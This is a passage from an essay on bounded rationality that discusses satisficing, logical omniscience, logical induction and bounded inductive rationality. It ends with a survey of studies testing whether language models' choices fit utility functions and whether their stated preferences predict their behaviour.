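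Real people's policies may be less sensible than this. Thorstad cites experiments in which people were slower and less confident on puzzles with a tempting wrong answer than on similar puzzles without one. They seem to notice the risk of error, but this doesn't show that they were right to ignore it, since they could check the tempting answer to the bat-and-ball puzzle in a few seconds by adding 10 cents to $1.10.

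Indirection also has trouble when a bad procedure leads to a good result. Thorstad describes Gertrude, a head of security who has seventeen hours of video of a customer she suspects of shoplifting. The first hour is extremely convincing, but she watches all seventeen before forming a belief. She wastes sixteen hours, yet her belief fits the evidence. It would be odd to call the belief irrational because she was too thorough.

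### Choosing how to choose

If an act is rational only because a rational procedure produced it, what makes the procedure rational? Someone deciding how much to save for retirement could use a spreadsheet or a rule of thumb, but choosing between these methods is also a decision, for which they could use a further method, and so on. Gilbert Ryle argued in 1949 that any theory on which every intelligent act needs intelligent planning first is absurd, because it leads to a regress like this. Mongin (2000), in *Does Optimization Imply Rationality?*, replies that an infinite regress is harmless if, from some level onwards, every further level gives the same recommendation.

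Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, proved that the regress settles in a particular sense. In his example, an agent can take $100, or take a prize that is $0 if a certain 500-digit number is prime and $200 if it isn't. The agent can see the number but doesn't know whether it is prime, so it is uncertain what the prize is worth. Trying to work out the answer is a further option. But the agent may not know how hard that would be, which adds uncertainty, and it could buy a book of algorithms to find out, which adds another option. Lipman looked for a point where this expansion stops. At that point, the list of options would include every way the agent has of reducing its uncertainty, and the description of its uncertainty would cover every option on the list.

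Levels 1, 2, 3 and so on generally aren't enough to reach that point, because a procedure that used one computation from every level would not belong to any of them. So Lipman continued the sequence beyond the finite levels, using the infinite numbers of set theory. He showed that the sequence always stops if there is some limit, however large, on how many aspects of its uncertainty the agent can learn about from a single computation. At that point, the agent takes whichever option it perceives as best.

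Lipman stresses that these levels are the modeller's way of arriving at a description of the agent, which doesn't go through them itself. He adds that his proof shows such a description exists but not how to construct it. The description takes the agent's perceptions as given, however mistaken they are. Suppose the 500-digit number ends in 5. It can't be prime, so the prize is $200, but an agent that overlooks this and takes the $100 is still choosing what it perceives as best. Lipman's theorem shows that economists can consistently describe limited agents as optimising, but it can't show that an act was rational, because any agent passes a test based on its own perceptions.

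In Mongin's example, the regress doesn't settle. A firm sets its output according to the wage rate and must pay for the programming that works out the best output. Suppose that the best output is 100 units when wages are low and 60 when they are high, and that a rule costs more the more different decisions it contains. The rule "100 if wages are low, 60 if they are high" is needlessly expensive, because "always 100" gives the same output for less money when wages are low, and "always 60" does when they are high. But choosing between these two constant rules takes another rule with two different decisions, so the same argument applies at every later level. The regress settles only if the best rule was constant from the start, which is rarely the case because a good rule usually depends on the wage rate.

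If all constant rules cost the same, the firm produces the same output at every level, and only the recommended rule keeps changing. This is a problem for indirection, under which one must judge the rule before judging the output, but not for someone who judges the output directly. Mongin uses the regress to cast doubt on the claim that optimising is always rational. He calls this an argument, not an impossibility theorem, and notes that the result might change if the wage rate didn't affect the costs at every level. He also points out that a routine such as "optimise up to a certain level, then stop" does settle, although it may be very inefficient.

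The philosopher Jon Elster similarly thought that people should at some level stop deliberating and act, and that they should do so by satisficing. People do have to stop somewhere, as Horvitz accepted for designers. Thorstad objects that acting without further thought doesn't guarantee even a satisfactory result. Satisficing also raises questions that people often deliberate about, such as where to set the threshold and when to change it. Elster can reply that people needn't deliberate about these, but he still has to explain why the resulting act is rational.

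### When good enough counts as right

One could answer that the act is rational because its results are good enough, an answer Thorstad calls weakening. The hotel search used satisficing as a decision procedure. Michael Slote made satisficing a standard of correctness in his contribution to Pettit and Slote's *Satisficing consequentialism* (1984). On his view, an act can be right if it is good enough, even though something better was available. Weakening suits someone choosing from a shelf of expensive vinegars, who could easily pick a decent bottle but might need half an hour to find the best one.

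It works less well in Slote's own example of a woman who asks a price she considers satisfactory for her house, although she could get more without extra delay or risk. *We Are Optimizers* describes a similar sale, in which Moe has five offers for his house, each 20% higher than the one before. He knows all of them, no time passes between them, the buyers are committed, and he cares only about the price. If the lowest offer is $200,000, the highest is $414,720. On Slote's standard, a seller who regards $250,000 as enough may take the third offer, $288,000, and give up $126,720 for nothing.

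Thorstad thinks this seems acceptable only because it is hard to imagine a sale in which the higher price has no drawbacks. A seller who doesn't want the money could give it to charity. Philip Pettit, replying to Slote, held that satisficing is an irrational policy unless there is a special reason for it. The vinegar shopper has such a reason, but Moe, who only has to compare five numbers, doesn't. According to Tucker, philosophers generally agree that people may choose the best option they are aware of, provided it is good enough, even if a better one exists. This principle permits the shopper's choice but doesn't permit Moe to refuse the highest offer.

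Weakening also doesn't explain the other two examples. Judged by its results, the mother's act is still wrong by Slote's standard, because few people would call a loan that leads to eviction good enough. And people who learn that the ball costs 5 cents say their answer of 10 cents was wrong, even though it might be close enough for someone who only wants a rough price.

### Weaker standards for plans and beliefs

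Pollock also wanted a weaker standard, but his version would not excuse Moe. Nobody can survey 2^300 plans for a week, so Pollock's agent adopts a master plan that is good enough and then keeps looking for small improvements. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this "locally global" planning. The agent holds its plan provisionally and changes it when new information or further reasoning reveals a better one. If Moe plans to take the third offer and notices the fifth, he has to change his plan.

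Small improvements don't always lead to a good plan. Suppose someone goes to the office and the gym next door on Mondays. Tuesday would be better for both, but moving only one would mean an extra trip into town, so neither change is an improvement on its own. A plan with 300 two-way decisions has 300 possible single changes and 44,850 pairs of changes. A computer could easily try all of these, but there are soon too many larger combinations to try. An agent can therefore do everything Pollock asks and still have a much worse plan than one it never considered. Pollock would accept this. His standard also doesn't specify how much time to spend on improvements, even though someone who revises their plan all week never carries it out.

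Cherniak's minimal rationality requires even less. An agent with certain beliefs and desires must do some, but not necessarily all, of the things they make appropriate. If its beliefs are inconsistent, it must sometimes remove some of the inconsistencies. Cherniak thought that trying to remove them all would be irrational, because the agent would have no time for more useful activities.

Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson object that it is hard to say what someone with inconsistent beliefs believes at all. Suppose Albert believes that p is true, that p entails q, and that q is false. No possible world fits all three beliefs, so it is unclear what he takes the world to be like. Cherniak answers that people can fall short of ideal rationality and still be intelligible, as long as they are minimally rational. Smith, for example, is easy enough to understand even though he looked into the petrol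 tank by the light of a match.

Anthony Appiah raised the opposite worry in 1990, asking whether such loose conditions are enough to characterise an agent. An agent that removed a few inconsistencies, but only on Tuesdays, would meet Cherniak's condition. Under Cherniak's theory of feasible inferences, however, an agent must meet stricter requirements where its memory makes the relevant information easy to reach. This agent would then be at fault for ignoring equally noticeable contradictions on other days. But Cherniak's theory of memory describes a typical human, so it doesn't settle whether Alice must draw an inference that is obvious to her but not to most people.

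Thorstad notes that Cherniak mainly wanted to find the minimum that must be true of someone for others to explain their behaviour by their beliefs and desires. A low standard suits that purpose better than it suits judging decisions. Moe, the traveller and the mother all meet Cherniak's condition on action, because each does *some* of what their beliefs and desires make appropriate. The condition therefore can't distinguish Moe's pointless sacrifice from the mother's mistake.

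### Separate verdicts on acts and procedures

Thorstad's own answer, level separation, is to judge the act, the procedure and the choice of procedure separately, each by a maximising standard. Booking a room is rational if no other room has a higher expected utility. Searching by satisficing is rational if no other way of searching has a higher expected utility, counting the effort it takes. That effort doesn't affect how good each room is, so a rational search can end in an irrational booking, as the traveller's did. Thorstad thinks people are tempted to call the booking rational because they want to credit her for deliberating well. He adds that philosophers should pay at least as much attention to procedures as to acts.

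This is a good answer to the regress. The levels don't have to agree, so one can judge the firm's output without waiting for a final verdict on its rules. People may also face only the first few levels, either because they can't respond to reasons at the twelfth or because doing nothing there is best. They also don't need a theory of their own thinking to handle the levels they do face. Some psychologists and philosophers hold that people decide whether to keep thinking largely by feelings, such as a sense that an answer is right or that something is wrong.

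Level separation also naturally describes the bat-and-ball problem. The intuitive answer is wrong, and the shortcut that produces it is the wrong method for this puzzle, but a general policy of trusting shortcuts may still be right.

In the mother's case, the separate verdicts have practical consequences. Suppose someone thinks it unjust for people to lose their homes unless their own irrational choices are to blame. They will conclude that the mother has no claim to help if they look only at the loan, but that she does if they look at how she divided her attention, which was the best she could do. Thorstad's emphasis on procedures favours helping her.

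But he also argues that taking the loan must have been irrational, because her family can blame her for it. This is hard to reconcile with "ought implies can". She was able to refuse the loan, and an evening's thought might have shown her that she should, but by hypothesis she had better uses for that evening. The same was true of her other decisions. Like the agent with twenty safes and one hour, she could have got any one decision right but not all of them. The best available division of her attention led to the loan, so she could have avoided it only by luck or by dividing her attention worse. Her family can be angry at what happened, but it is hard to identify anything she should have done differently.

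Thorstad could drop the claim about blame and use "irrational" to evaluate the act. He already allows that an act can fall short of the best and still be highly rational, and he doesn't expect people to calculate the expected utility of everything they do. His standard for acts would then be a standard of correctness of the kind Bales described, and the loan would be a mistake that isn't the mother's fault.

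It would still be unclear which probabilities to use when judging the act. If they reflect only what the mother had noticed, the loan may well have had the highest expected utility, in which case it was rational. If they reflect everything her evidence supports, level separation has the same odd implication as the ideal standard, that an agent which sensibly walks away from the safe has acted wrongly. Thorstad's treatment of belief suggests that he would use all the evidence. In *The zetetic turn and the procedural turn*, Loeb wonders whether Mainz has more people than Lübeck. The first two dozen facts he considers all favour Mainz, so he stops there, although his total evidence favours Lübeck. Thorstad treats this as a rational inquiry that leads to an irrational belief.

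A compromise would be to judge the act only by what the agent could have worked out with effort that seemed worthwhile at the time. On this version, the fault lies in the procedure as well as the act, because the best procedure wouldn't skip worthwhile thinking. Suppose someone about to bet on "10 cents" feels uneasy, and such unease means a 50% chance of error. With the same figures as before, checking would save 0.5 × 20 = 10 cents on average for 2 cents' worth of effort. Someone who doesn't check can then be criticised for how they decided, and the lost bet results from that. Similarly, if the mother had some sign that the loan was dangerous and could have confirmed it with a minute's look at the repayment schedule, her family can fairly complain that she didn't look.

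## What can be required of an agent that cannot work out what its beliefs imply?

To judge whether the repayment schedule was worth a minute's look, the mother needed some idea of how likely it was to contain bad news. Suppose she knew the loan's size, interest rate and length, and the schedule only works out what they imply. An agent with coherent probabilities would then already be certain of every figure on it, so ordinary probability theory cannot represent the uncertainty that made looking worthwhile.

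### Certainty about every calculation

Logical omniscience is the requirement that an agent be certain of every logical truth and every consequence of its beliefs. It follows from the seemingly harmless rule that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) applies this rule to the claim that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows from basic arithmetic, so an agent certain of basic arithmetic must be certain of the claim. If the claim is false, the agent must give it a probability of 0. Most people would give it a probability of 10%, which is incoherent in either case.

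Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, show how this affects a choice. An agent can take a payment of 0.6, or a bet that pays the value of the 10^100th binary digit of pi. The only guidance in the standard theory is to calculate the digit, then bet if it is 1 and take the payment if it is 0. Calculating that digit is probably infeasible. If no feasible method predicts such digits better than chance, the bet is worth about 0.5, so the sensible choice is surely the payment. But a coherent agent cannot value the bet at 0.5, just as it could not give the code to the safe a probability of one in a million.

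A coherent agent also has no reason to calculate. With even chances for the digit, calculating it first would yield 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8 on average, so the calculation is worth 0.2. It is worth nothing to an agent that already knows the digit. Computation therefore has value only under probabilities that the axioms forbid. I. J. Good called such provisional estimates "dynamic probabilities", and *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) relays the point that they cannot obey the standard axioms. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the question of whether an ideal agent, with all its information immediately available, would reason at all.

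Working out probabilities can also be hard when the beliefs are not about mathematics. Horvitz pointed to networks of connected beliefs, such as those linking diseases to symptoms. Calculating exact probabilities in these networks is NP-hard in the worst case, so a fast general method can exist only if P equals NP.

*At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel 2026) considers probabilities for every statement in the language of arithmetic. If all the truths of arithmetic must get probability 1, no program can compute these probabilities, however fast it runs. A formula of arithmetic can define anything a program can compute, but a formula that defined these probabilities would also define arithmetical truth, and a theorem of Alfred Tarski's rules that out.

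The natural way to weaken the requirement is to demand certainty only about what the axioms prove. Mercier and colleagues show that a formula can then define suitable probabilities, but that no program can compute them. A program that calculated each probability to within 0.1 would give at least 0.9 to every claim that the axioms prove and at most 0.1 to every claim that they refute. Logicians have long known that no program can separate the two groups in this way.

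This supports an appeal to "ought implies can" more strongly than Cherniak's truth table did, because a faster computer would not help. But it rules out only a general method, since a program can store the answers to a short list of claims.

### Savage's bet and Hacking's weaker coherence

Leonard Savage raised the problem against his own theory in 1967. He observed that a person who has to bet on a remote digit of pi could comply fully with the theory only by computing the digit, which would be wasteful if the computation cost more than the prize. According to Garrabrant and colleagues, he wanted an extension of probability theory that accounted for the resources used in thinking. The agent also needs probabilities for what it will learn by thinking, so adding those resources to the list of consequences isn't enough.

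In the same year, the philosopher Ian Hacking proposed to tie coherence to what a person has actually worked out. Someone who has checked only that 8,051 isn't divisible by 2, 3 or 5 might give it a 0.4 probability of being prime, since roughly four in ten numbers of that size that pass those checks are prime. Full coherence requires a probability of 0, because 8,051 is 83 × 97. On Hacking's proposal, 0.4 is acceptable until the person discovers the factors. Their probabilities must still fit together in the ways they have noticed, so they should give 0.6 to its not being prime.

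A bookmaker who knew the factors could sell this person a worthless ticket for 40 cents. In the Dutch book argument, such a certain loss is a sign of irrationality, but here it shows only that the bookmaker knew more, like someone who has already heard the result of a race. Hacking therefore looked for weaker versions of the Dutch book test. A natural one would count only losses to a bookmaker who knows no more than the bettor.

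Garrabrant and colleagues object that this kind of proposal gives no guidance on which probability to hold before one finds the proof. Someone who, for no reason, put the chance that 8,051 is prime at 0.99 would be as coherent as someone who put it at 0.4.

The proposal also requires very little effort of an agent. Hacking allowed that a person can know p, and know that p implies q, without knowing q, because they haven't put the two together. That describes Smith, who looked into the petrol tank by the light of a match. His confidence that he was safe was consistent with everything he had worked out. It seems wrong to excuse him on that ground, when the inference would have taken a second.

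### Levi's commitment and performance

Isaac Levi keeps the full standard of rationality and allows for human limits when judging how well agents meet it. In 1991 he distinguished an agent's commitments from its performance. Someone who fully believes a claim is committed to believing everything that follows from it and to keeping their probabilities coherent, much as someone who makes a promise is obliged to keep it. Nobody meets this commitment completely, but we can fairly judge agents on their effort. This includes whether they work out consequences when they matter and the work isn't too demanding, and whether they improve their abilities through training, therapy, or aids such as paper and calculators.

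Smith and the person who assigns probability 0.4 to "8,051 is prime" both fall short of their commitments. Smith performed badly because he missed an easy inference on which his life depended. The other person has done nothing wrong if nothing depends on whether 8,051 is prime.

Whether this respects "ought implies can" depends on what a commitment is. Levi compares commitments to promises, which suggests that they are real obligations. A debtor who can't pay this month still owes the money, so inability doesn't obviously cancel a commitment. But people can generally pay their debts. Most of us would say that a promise to recite every digit of pi was void from the start, not that it had been broken. No program can be coherent over the whole of arithmetic, so a commitment to such coherence looks more like the void promise than the debt. If it is still an obligation, Levi has rejected "ought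 implies can".

On the other reading, an agent's commitments are simply what its beliefs imply. They set a standard of correctness but don't require the agent to do anything. All requirements come from the rules about performance, which adjust to what the agent can do. This reading is consistent with "ought implies can", and I think it is the better way to defend Levi.

Levi's view, however, does not settle the choice that worried Savage. An agent offered either 0.6 or a bet on the 10^100th digit can't honour its commitment with any reasonable effort. Judged by effort, it is blameless even if it takes the bet, which would be a mistake. The condition that the work should not be "too expensive" has the same problem, because a calculation worth 0.2 to an agent that assigns even chances is worth nothing by the probabilities to which that agent is committed. Levi's view therefore needs a separate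 account of which probabilities are good ones to use while the calculation is unfinished.

### Prices that no efficient trader can exploit

Garrabrant and colleagues tried to supply such an account. They treat an agent's probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a claim is worth $1 if the claim is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 75 cents represents a probability of 75%. The set-up has three parts:

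- The *market* is the agent's list of prices, which it revises every day.
- The *deductive process* is a slow source of proofs. On day n, it might have produced every theorem whose proof takes at most n characters.
- The *traders* are programs that see the history of prices, including today's, and decide how many shares to buy or sell. The time each takes to produce its strategy may grow only polynomially with the number of the day.

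The agent has to write down its prices, which separates what it already believes from what it could work out. Anyone knows that 1 + 1 is even, but if the sum were written out with sixteen ones, most people would have to count them.

Suppose the agent prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 10, the trader is never more than $4.50 down before then. On day 10 it holds $10 worth of shares, bought for $5, and from then on it gains 50 cents a day for ever. A trader *exploits* the market in this sense if there is a fixed limit on its possible losses but none on its possible gains. Each day, these possible losses and gains cover every way the open questions could still turn out, given the theorems proved so far.

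The trader doesn't need to know which claims are true. Suppose it buys ten shares in one claim at 20 cents each and ten in another at 30 cents each, for $5 in total. If the deductive process then proves that at least one of the claims is true, the shares are worth at least $10, even if nobody ever finds out which claim is true.

A market is a *logical inductor* if no efficiently computable trader exploits it. This criterion weakens the usual ban on Dutch books in two ways. Traders may make some money, as long as they can't make an unlimited amount at limited risk, and the criterion covers only strategies that a program can find reasonably quickly.

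Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable logical inductor exists, using a construction that requires each trader's orders to change smoothly as prices change. Without this restriction, a trader could profit at every price from the claim "my price today is below 50 cents" by buying it when the price is below 50 cents, since it is then true, and selling it otherwise. If its orders change smoothly, a trader that switches from buying to selling must do neither at some price in between. The algorithm limits how much each trader can lose, combines more and more traders into one, and then looks for prices at which the combined trader can gain almost nothing.

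Many properties of good reasoning follow from this criterion. If a price kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy low and sell high for ever, so every price must settle. The limiting prices are fully coherent. More importantly, prices come to reflect patterns before the proofs are available. Imagine a program that always outputs 0, 1 or 2 but takes longer and longer to run. After enough cases, long before the program has finished its next run, the market prices "the next output is 0, 1 or 2" near $1, and its prices for the three outputs add up to about $1. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy learning to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking enough of them.

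The price of "this digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents for increasingly remote digits of pi that no available method can predict. Savage's bettor needed this number, which Hacking and Levi could not supply.

But the criterion only constrains the long run. Changing the prices on any finite number of days doesn't stop a market from being a logical inductor, so a logical inductor could price "1 + 1 = 2" at 5 cents for a million days. Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that no program can compute, for every theorem and every margin, a day after which the price stays within that margin of $1. Prices of unprovable claims settle below $1, so such a program would let us tell theorems from other claims by waiting, and no general method for doing that exists.

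They also concede that their algorithm has "abysmal runtime" and no way to focus on a question that matters for a decision. The algorithm satisfies "ought implies can" in the sense that someone has written the program down, but an agent that must decide this afternoon can't run it for long enough to benefit.

### Testing promises of reward

Oesterheld and colleagues explain that maximising expected utility with a logical inductor's prices fails as a theory of choice, because it is hard to say what *would* happen if the agent acted differently. An agent that wrongly expects an option to go badly may never take it, and so never get the evidence that would correct the mistake. Their own standard, bounded inductive rationality, deals with this by requiring the agent to experiment.

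The agent faces an endless series of choices. In each round it picks an option, writes down an estimate of its reward, and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. It also has a list of hypotheses, which are programs that recommend an option in each round and state the reward to expect. Oesterheld and colleagues call this figure the hypothesis's promise. They impose two requirements:

- *No overestimation*: in the long run, the agent's estimates are not higher on average than the rewards it receives.
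- *Coverage*: if a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must keep testing it by taking the option it recommends. The agent may go on rejecting the hypothesis only if the rewards in these tests fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

Suppose that each round offers a known payment, alternately 0.3 and 0.6, or a bet on a new and much more remote binary digit of pi. The agent can't predict the digits, so they are as good as coin tosses, and the bet pays 0.5 on average. Three hypotheses show how the requirements work together:

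| Recommendation | Promise | Average reward when tested | May the agent reject it for ever? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the payment | The payment | The payment | No |
| Take the bet | 0.49 | 0.50 | No |
| Take the bet | 0.80 | 0.50 | Yes, if it keeps testing |

The agent can't keep rejecting "take the payment" forever, so its estimate must eventually be at least 0.6 in the rounds that offer 0.6. In the other rounds, it must eventually be at least 0.49. The same goes for promises of 0.499, 0.4999 and so on, so in the long run the estimate can't stay below 0.5. The agent's estimates therefore average at least (0.5 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.55.

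The ban on overestimation now requires the agent to earn what it estimates. Always taking the payment yields 0.45 on average, and always betting yields 0.5. The agent can reach 0.55 only by betting when the payment is 0.3 and taking the payment when it is 0.6, in all but a vanishing share of rounds. An agent that satisfies both requirements therefore learns to treat the digit as an even chance without computing the digit.

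The approach also handles a case in which logical omniscience is impossible. An agent chooses between 0.5 and an option that pays 1 if the agent's program takes the 0.5 and nothing otherwise. Suppose that the agent always maximises, doesn't randomise, and knows everything that its program implies. If it knows that it will take the 0.5, the other option is worth 1, so it should take that instead. If it knows that it will take the other option, that option is worth nothing, so it should take the 0.5. No agent can therefore fit this description, however fast its computer. An agent that tests hypotheses learns to take the 0.5, because a promise of 0.5 for doing so always comes true.

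To build such an agent, Oesterheld and colleagues hold an auction among the hypotheses in each round. The highest bidder determines the choice, pays the reward it predicted and receives the actual reward, so hypotheses that overestimate rewards run out of money. Each hypothesis also gets a small allowance so that it can afford further tests. The total allowance per round shrinks towards zero, but the sum each hypothesis receives over time grows without limit.

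Speed is less of a problem here than for logical induction. If every hypothesis runs within a certain time limit, the agent needs only slightly more time than that per round as the rounds go on, though Oesterheld and colleagues prove that it can't run within the limit itself except in trivial cases. But the agent may need a great many rounds before it makes good choices.

### What a long-run guarantee can demand now

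Oesterheld and colleagues acknowledge that an agent need not treat remote digits as even chances from the start. They add that no theory could tell people in practice what odds to bet at on an unproved conjecture, or how best to use ten hours of computing on an arbitrary problem. They see these limits as a consequence of the method's generality. Russell and Subramanian's bounded optimality does apply to a program with a limited life, but the program that meets it is usually hard to find.

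Suppose an agent makes only a thousand decisions before someone switches it off. Whatever it did, some continuation of its record would satisfy a requirement about the infinite long run, and another would violate it. So the requirement, taken literally, can't be used to show that any of the thousand decisions was wrong. It constrains how the agent's program would behave if it ran for ever.

An agent with a short life can still meet a more modest requirement. It can compare what its methods led it to expect with what it received, stop relying on a method whose results keep falling short, and occasionally try one that it has dismissed. This takes little more than a record of past results. It works when decisions resemble one another, as bets on digits do, but someone who has to decide once whether to stake their savings on a mathematical conjecture has no record of similar decisions to consult.

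Testing can also be dangerous. In Oesterheld and colleagues' model, the worst result of a test is a reward of 0, and another round always follows. The agent seeks only the current round's reward, regardless of how its choice affects later rounds. Without further safeguards, the coverage requirement would lead an agent in a world with irreversible losses to test a poison if it looked promising.

Researchers have continued to look for something better than logical induction. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* called for a theory that would estimate how much computation a reasoner needs for a given task, which logical induction does not provide. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, still presents logical induction as "one answer" to the question of how to assign probabilities to unproved statements.

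*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) takes a different approach. It develops the idea of an algorithm that estimates a mathematical quantity from a set of rough arguments about it. The paper contrasts this deductive method with logical induction, which gives more weight to whatever has predicted well so far.

An estimator could first put the probability that 8,051 is prime at about 11%, because about 11% of numbers of that size are prime. The argument that 2, 3 and 5 don't divide it raises the estimate to about 42%, and the argument that 83 does lowers it to 0. Each step concerns this number alone, so an agent facing a single decision could use the result at once. Nobody has yet built an estimator that handles arguments of every kind, and the research so far is mostly about which properties it should have.

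## How do trained language models measure up?

Logical inductors and heuristic estimators are mostly theoretical, but researchers can give a large language model the same choice thousands of times and compare its answers with a standard. They have mainly tested models for coherence and for good use of limited computation.

### Fitting a utility function to a model's choices

Tests of economic rationality such as STEER, a benchmark that Narun Raman and colleagues published in 2024, ask models questions about decisions and grade the answers. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) objected that such work tends to treat each preference as an isolated answer. They looked instead for an order behind a model's choices. They wrote descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot, and repeatedly asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer, requiring them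 to reply "A" or "B". They presented each pair in both orders and pooled the answers.

They then looked for a mean utility μ and a variance σ² for each outcome, such that the chance of the model choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

where Φ is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. If x has a mean of 1, y has a mean of 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time.

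The fitted utilities predicted choices better for larger models than for smaller ones. Cycles were also rarer in larger models. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle, compared with the 25% expected if a model chose at random between each pair.

Larger models also answered more decisively, which Mazeika and colleagues treat as a sign of completeness. But a model that can reply only "A" or "B" cannot express a preferential gap, like the one between the Fabergé egg and the wedding album. Its answers could split evenly either because it has such a gap or because it is indifferent.

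A good fit on sure outcomes supports only completeness and transitivity. To test expected utility, the researchers added gambles, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, and compared each gamble's fitted utility with the average utility of its outcomes. The two were closer in larger models, even when the model had to supply the probabilities itself. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election roughly matched the average over the possible candidates.

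This test depends on how the researchers measured utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern derived the distances between utilities from choices between gambles. Here, the researchers inferred them largely from how consistently a model picks one outcome over another. An agent that always picked the outcome it preferred would reveal the order of its preferences but not the distances between them, so we could learn little about such an agent from this test.

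When the choice was between $1,000 now and a different sum later, larger models moved away from the textbook exponential curve, in which each month of delay reduces a reward's value by the same percentage. A hyperbolic curve, which falls steeply at first and then more gently, fitted them better. For example, an agent that divides a reward by one plus the number of months of delay prefers $1,000 now to $1,500 in a month, but $1,500 in thirteen months to $1,000 in twelve. After a year, it will want to switch to the $1,000. The axioms don't rule out such changes over time, and people often discount the future in a similar way.

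### Answers that change with the wording

Pooling results from both orders of the options can hide a bias towards one position. If a model always answers "A", each outcome is chosen half the time, and the model looks indifferent between them. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) reports results for each order separately. The study tested 30 models on choices between a short-term and a long-term option, then swapped the order or changed the labels from a and b to x and y. At some time horizons, most models gave nearly the same answers under the new labels. At others, several model families were less stable, and the order of the options also affected their answers. Describing the scenario differently shifted some models' preference for the long-term option by more than 20 percentage points but hardly affected others.

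The study concludes that a model whose choice flips when the options switch order is responding to how the options are presented, not expressing a preference. That seems right if the flips are frequent. But people's choices also change with the wording, as they did in Allais's gambles, and few would conclude that people have no preferences.

Another explanation for unstable answers is that a model's choices come from more than one ranking. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) found that several rankings predict a model's choices better than one does. Mixing rankings can produce cycles even if each ranking is coherent. Suppose a model uses each of these a third of the time: A over B over C, B over C over A, and C over A over B. It will then choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two-thirds of the time.

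Models do worse when researchers ask for numbers. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked six models for numerical judgements about a person's preferences over flights, apartments and hotels, such as how much the person would pay for a given option. They found large and persistent inconsistencies, and concluded that no single utility function could faithfully summarise the answers. These findings are compatible with the results on pairs of outcomes, because a model can rank three flights consistently and still give inconsistent prices for them. The questions were also about someone else's preferences rather than the model's own.

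Even a perfectly stable answer might not reveal a preference of the model's own. Mazeika and colleagues calculated from GPT-4o's choices that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. They also report that the same model may deny preferring one country's people to another's when asked directly. Both the choices and the denial are text the model produced in response to a prompt, and no lives depend on either. Deciding which of them reveals a preference requires evidence about what the model does in other situations.

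### Do fitted utilities predict what models do?

Mazeika and colleagues looked for evidence that models maximise utility by asking open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. This is some evidence of maximising, but the models were only naming the option they preferred.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models would work harder for outcomes that they rank highly. They tested seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5. They first fitted utilities to the models' choices about policies and about saving lives of different nationalities, religions and species. The utilities predicted 94% of the choices held back from the fitting, and at least 89% for every model and subject.

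The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. The prompt promised that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's entry won. In one version the outcome came from the top third of that model's own ranking, and in the other from the bottom third. Three other models judged the two entries without seeing the promises. Zhou and Ackerman ran the same comparison with other changes to the prompt:

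| Change to the prompt | Comparison | How often the changed version won (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Highly ranked outcome | Low-ranked outcome | 51.2% (48.7–53.6) |
| Plea to make a strong effort | No plea | 76.8% (71.8–81.8) |
| "World-class" writer | "Skilled" writer | 61.2% (57.1–65.7) |
| Harmful outcome | No outcome mentioned | 40.5% (35.7–45.3) |

The models wrote better when urged to try harder, so they evidently had room to improve, but promising an outcome they ranked highly did not improve their writing. They wrote worse when winning would fund something harmful, which suggests they did not ignore the sponsor altogether. However, developers had probably trained the models to avoid the harmful causes the researchers picked, so this may be a learned reaction to harmful text and not a sign that the models were weighing outcomes.

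Preferences may still predict other behaviour. Zhou and Ackerman cite a 2026 study by Slama and colleagues, who found that models' preferences matched their refusals and their advice about donations, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks.

A utility function can fit an agent's choices perfectly even if the agent is not maximising it. A program that always picked the alphabetically first description would have complete and transitive preferences, so some utility function would fit them, even though the program ignores the outcomes they describe. It would probably fail the test with gambles, so that test is more informative than a good fit on sure outcomes. But passing it would show only that the model chooses *as if* it maximised expected utility.

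Mazeika and colleagues trained simple formulas to predict an outcome's utility from a language model's internal activity as it processes the outcome's description. In larger models, these formulas predicted choices almost as well as the fitted utilities did. This shows that the models contain the information, but not that they use it to choose. Testing that would require altering the relevant activity and checking whether the choices change to match.

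### Consistent errors and random ones

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether models fail by consistently doing the wrong thing or by doing different things each time. They divided errors into bias and variance, as in the example of the clinic's waiting times, but measured how one model's answers vary over repeated runs on the same question. Their measure of "error-incoherence" is

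variance / (bias² + variance)

with both parts summed over all the questions. This is a different property from coherence in the sense of obeying the axioms.

Suppose a coding task has one test, which a model passes with probability p. The squared bias is then (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p), so the measure equals p. A model that always fails scores 0%, and one that passes nine times in ten scores 90%. A high score therefore means only that a model's failures are irregular, not that the model is bad.

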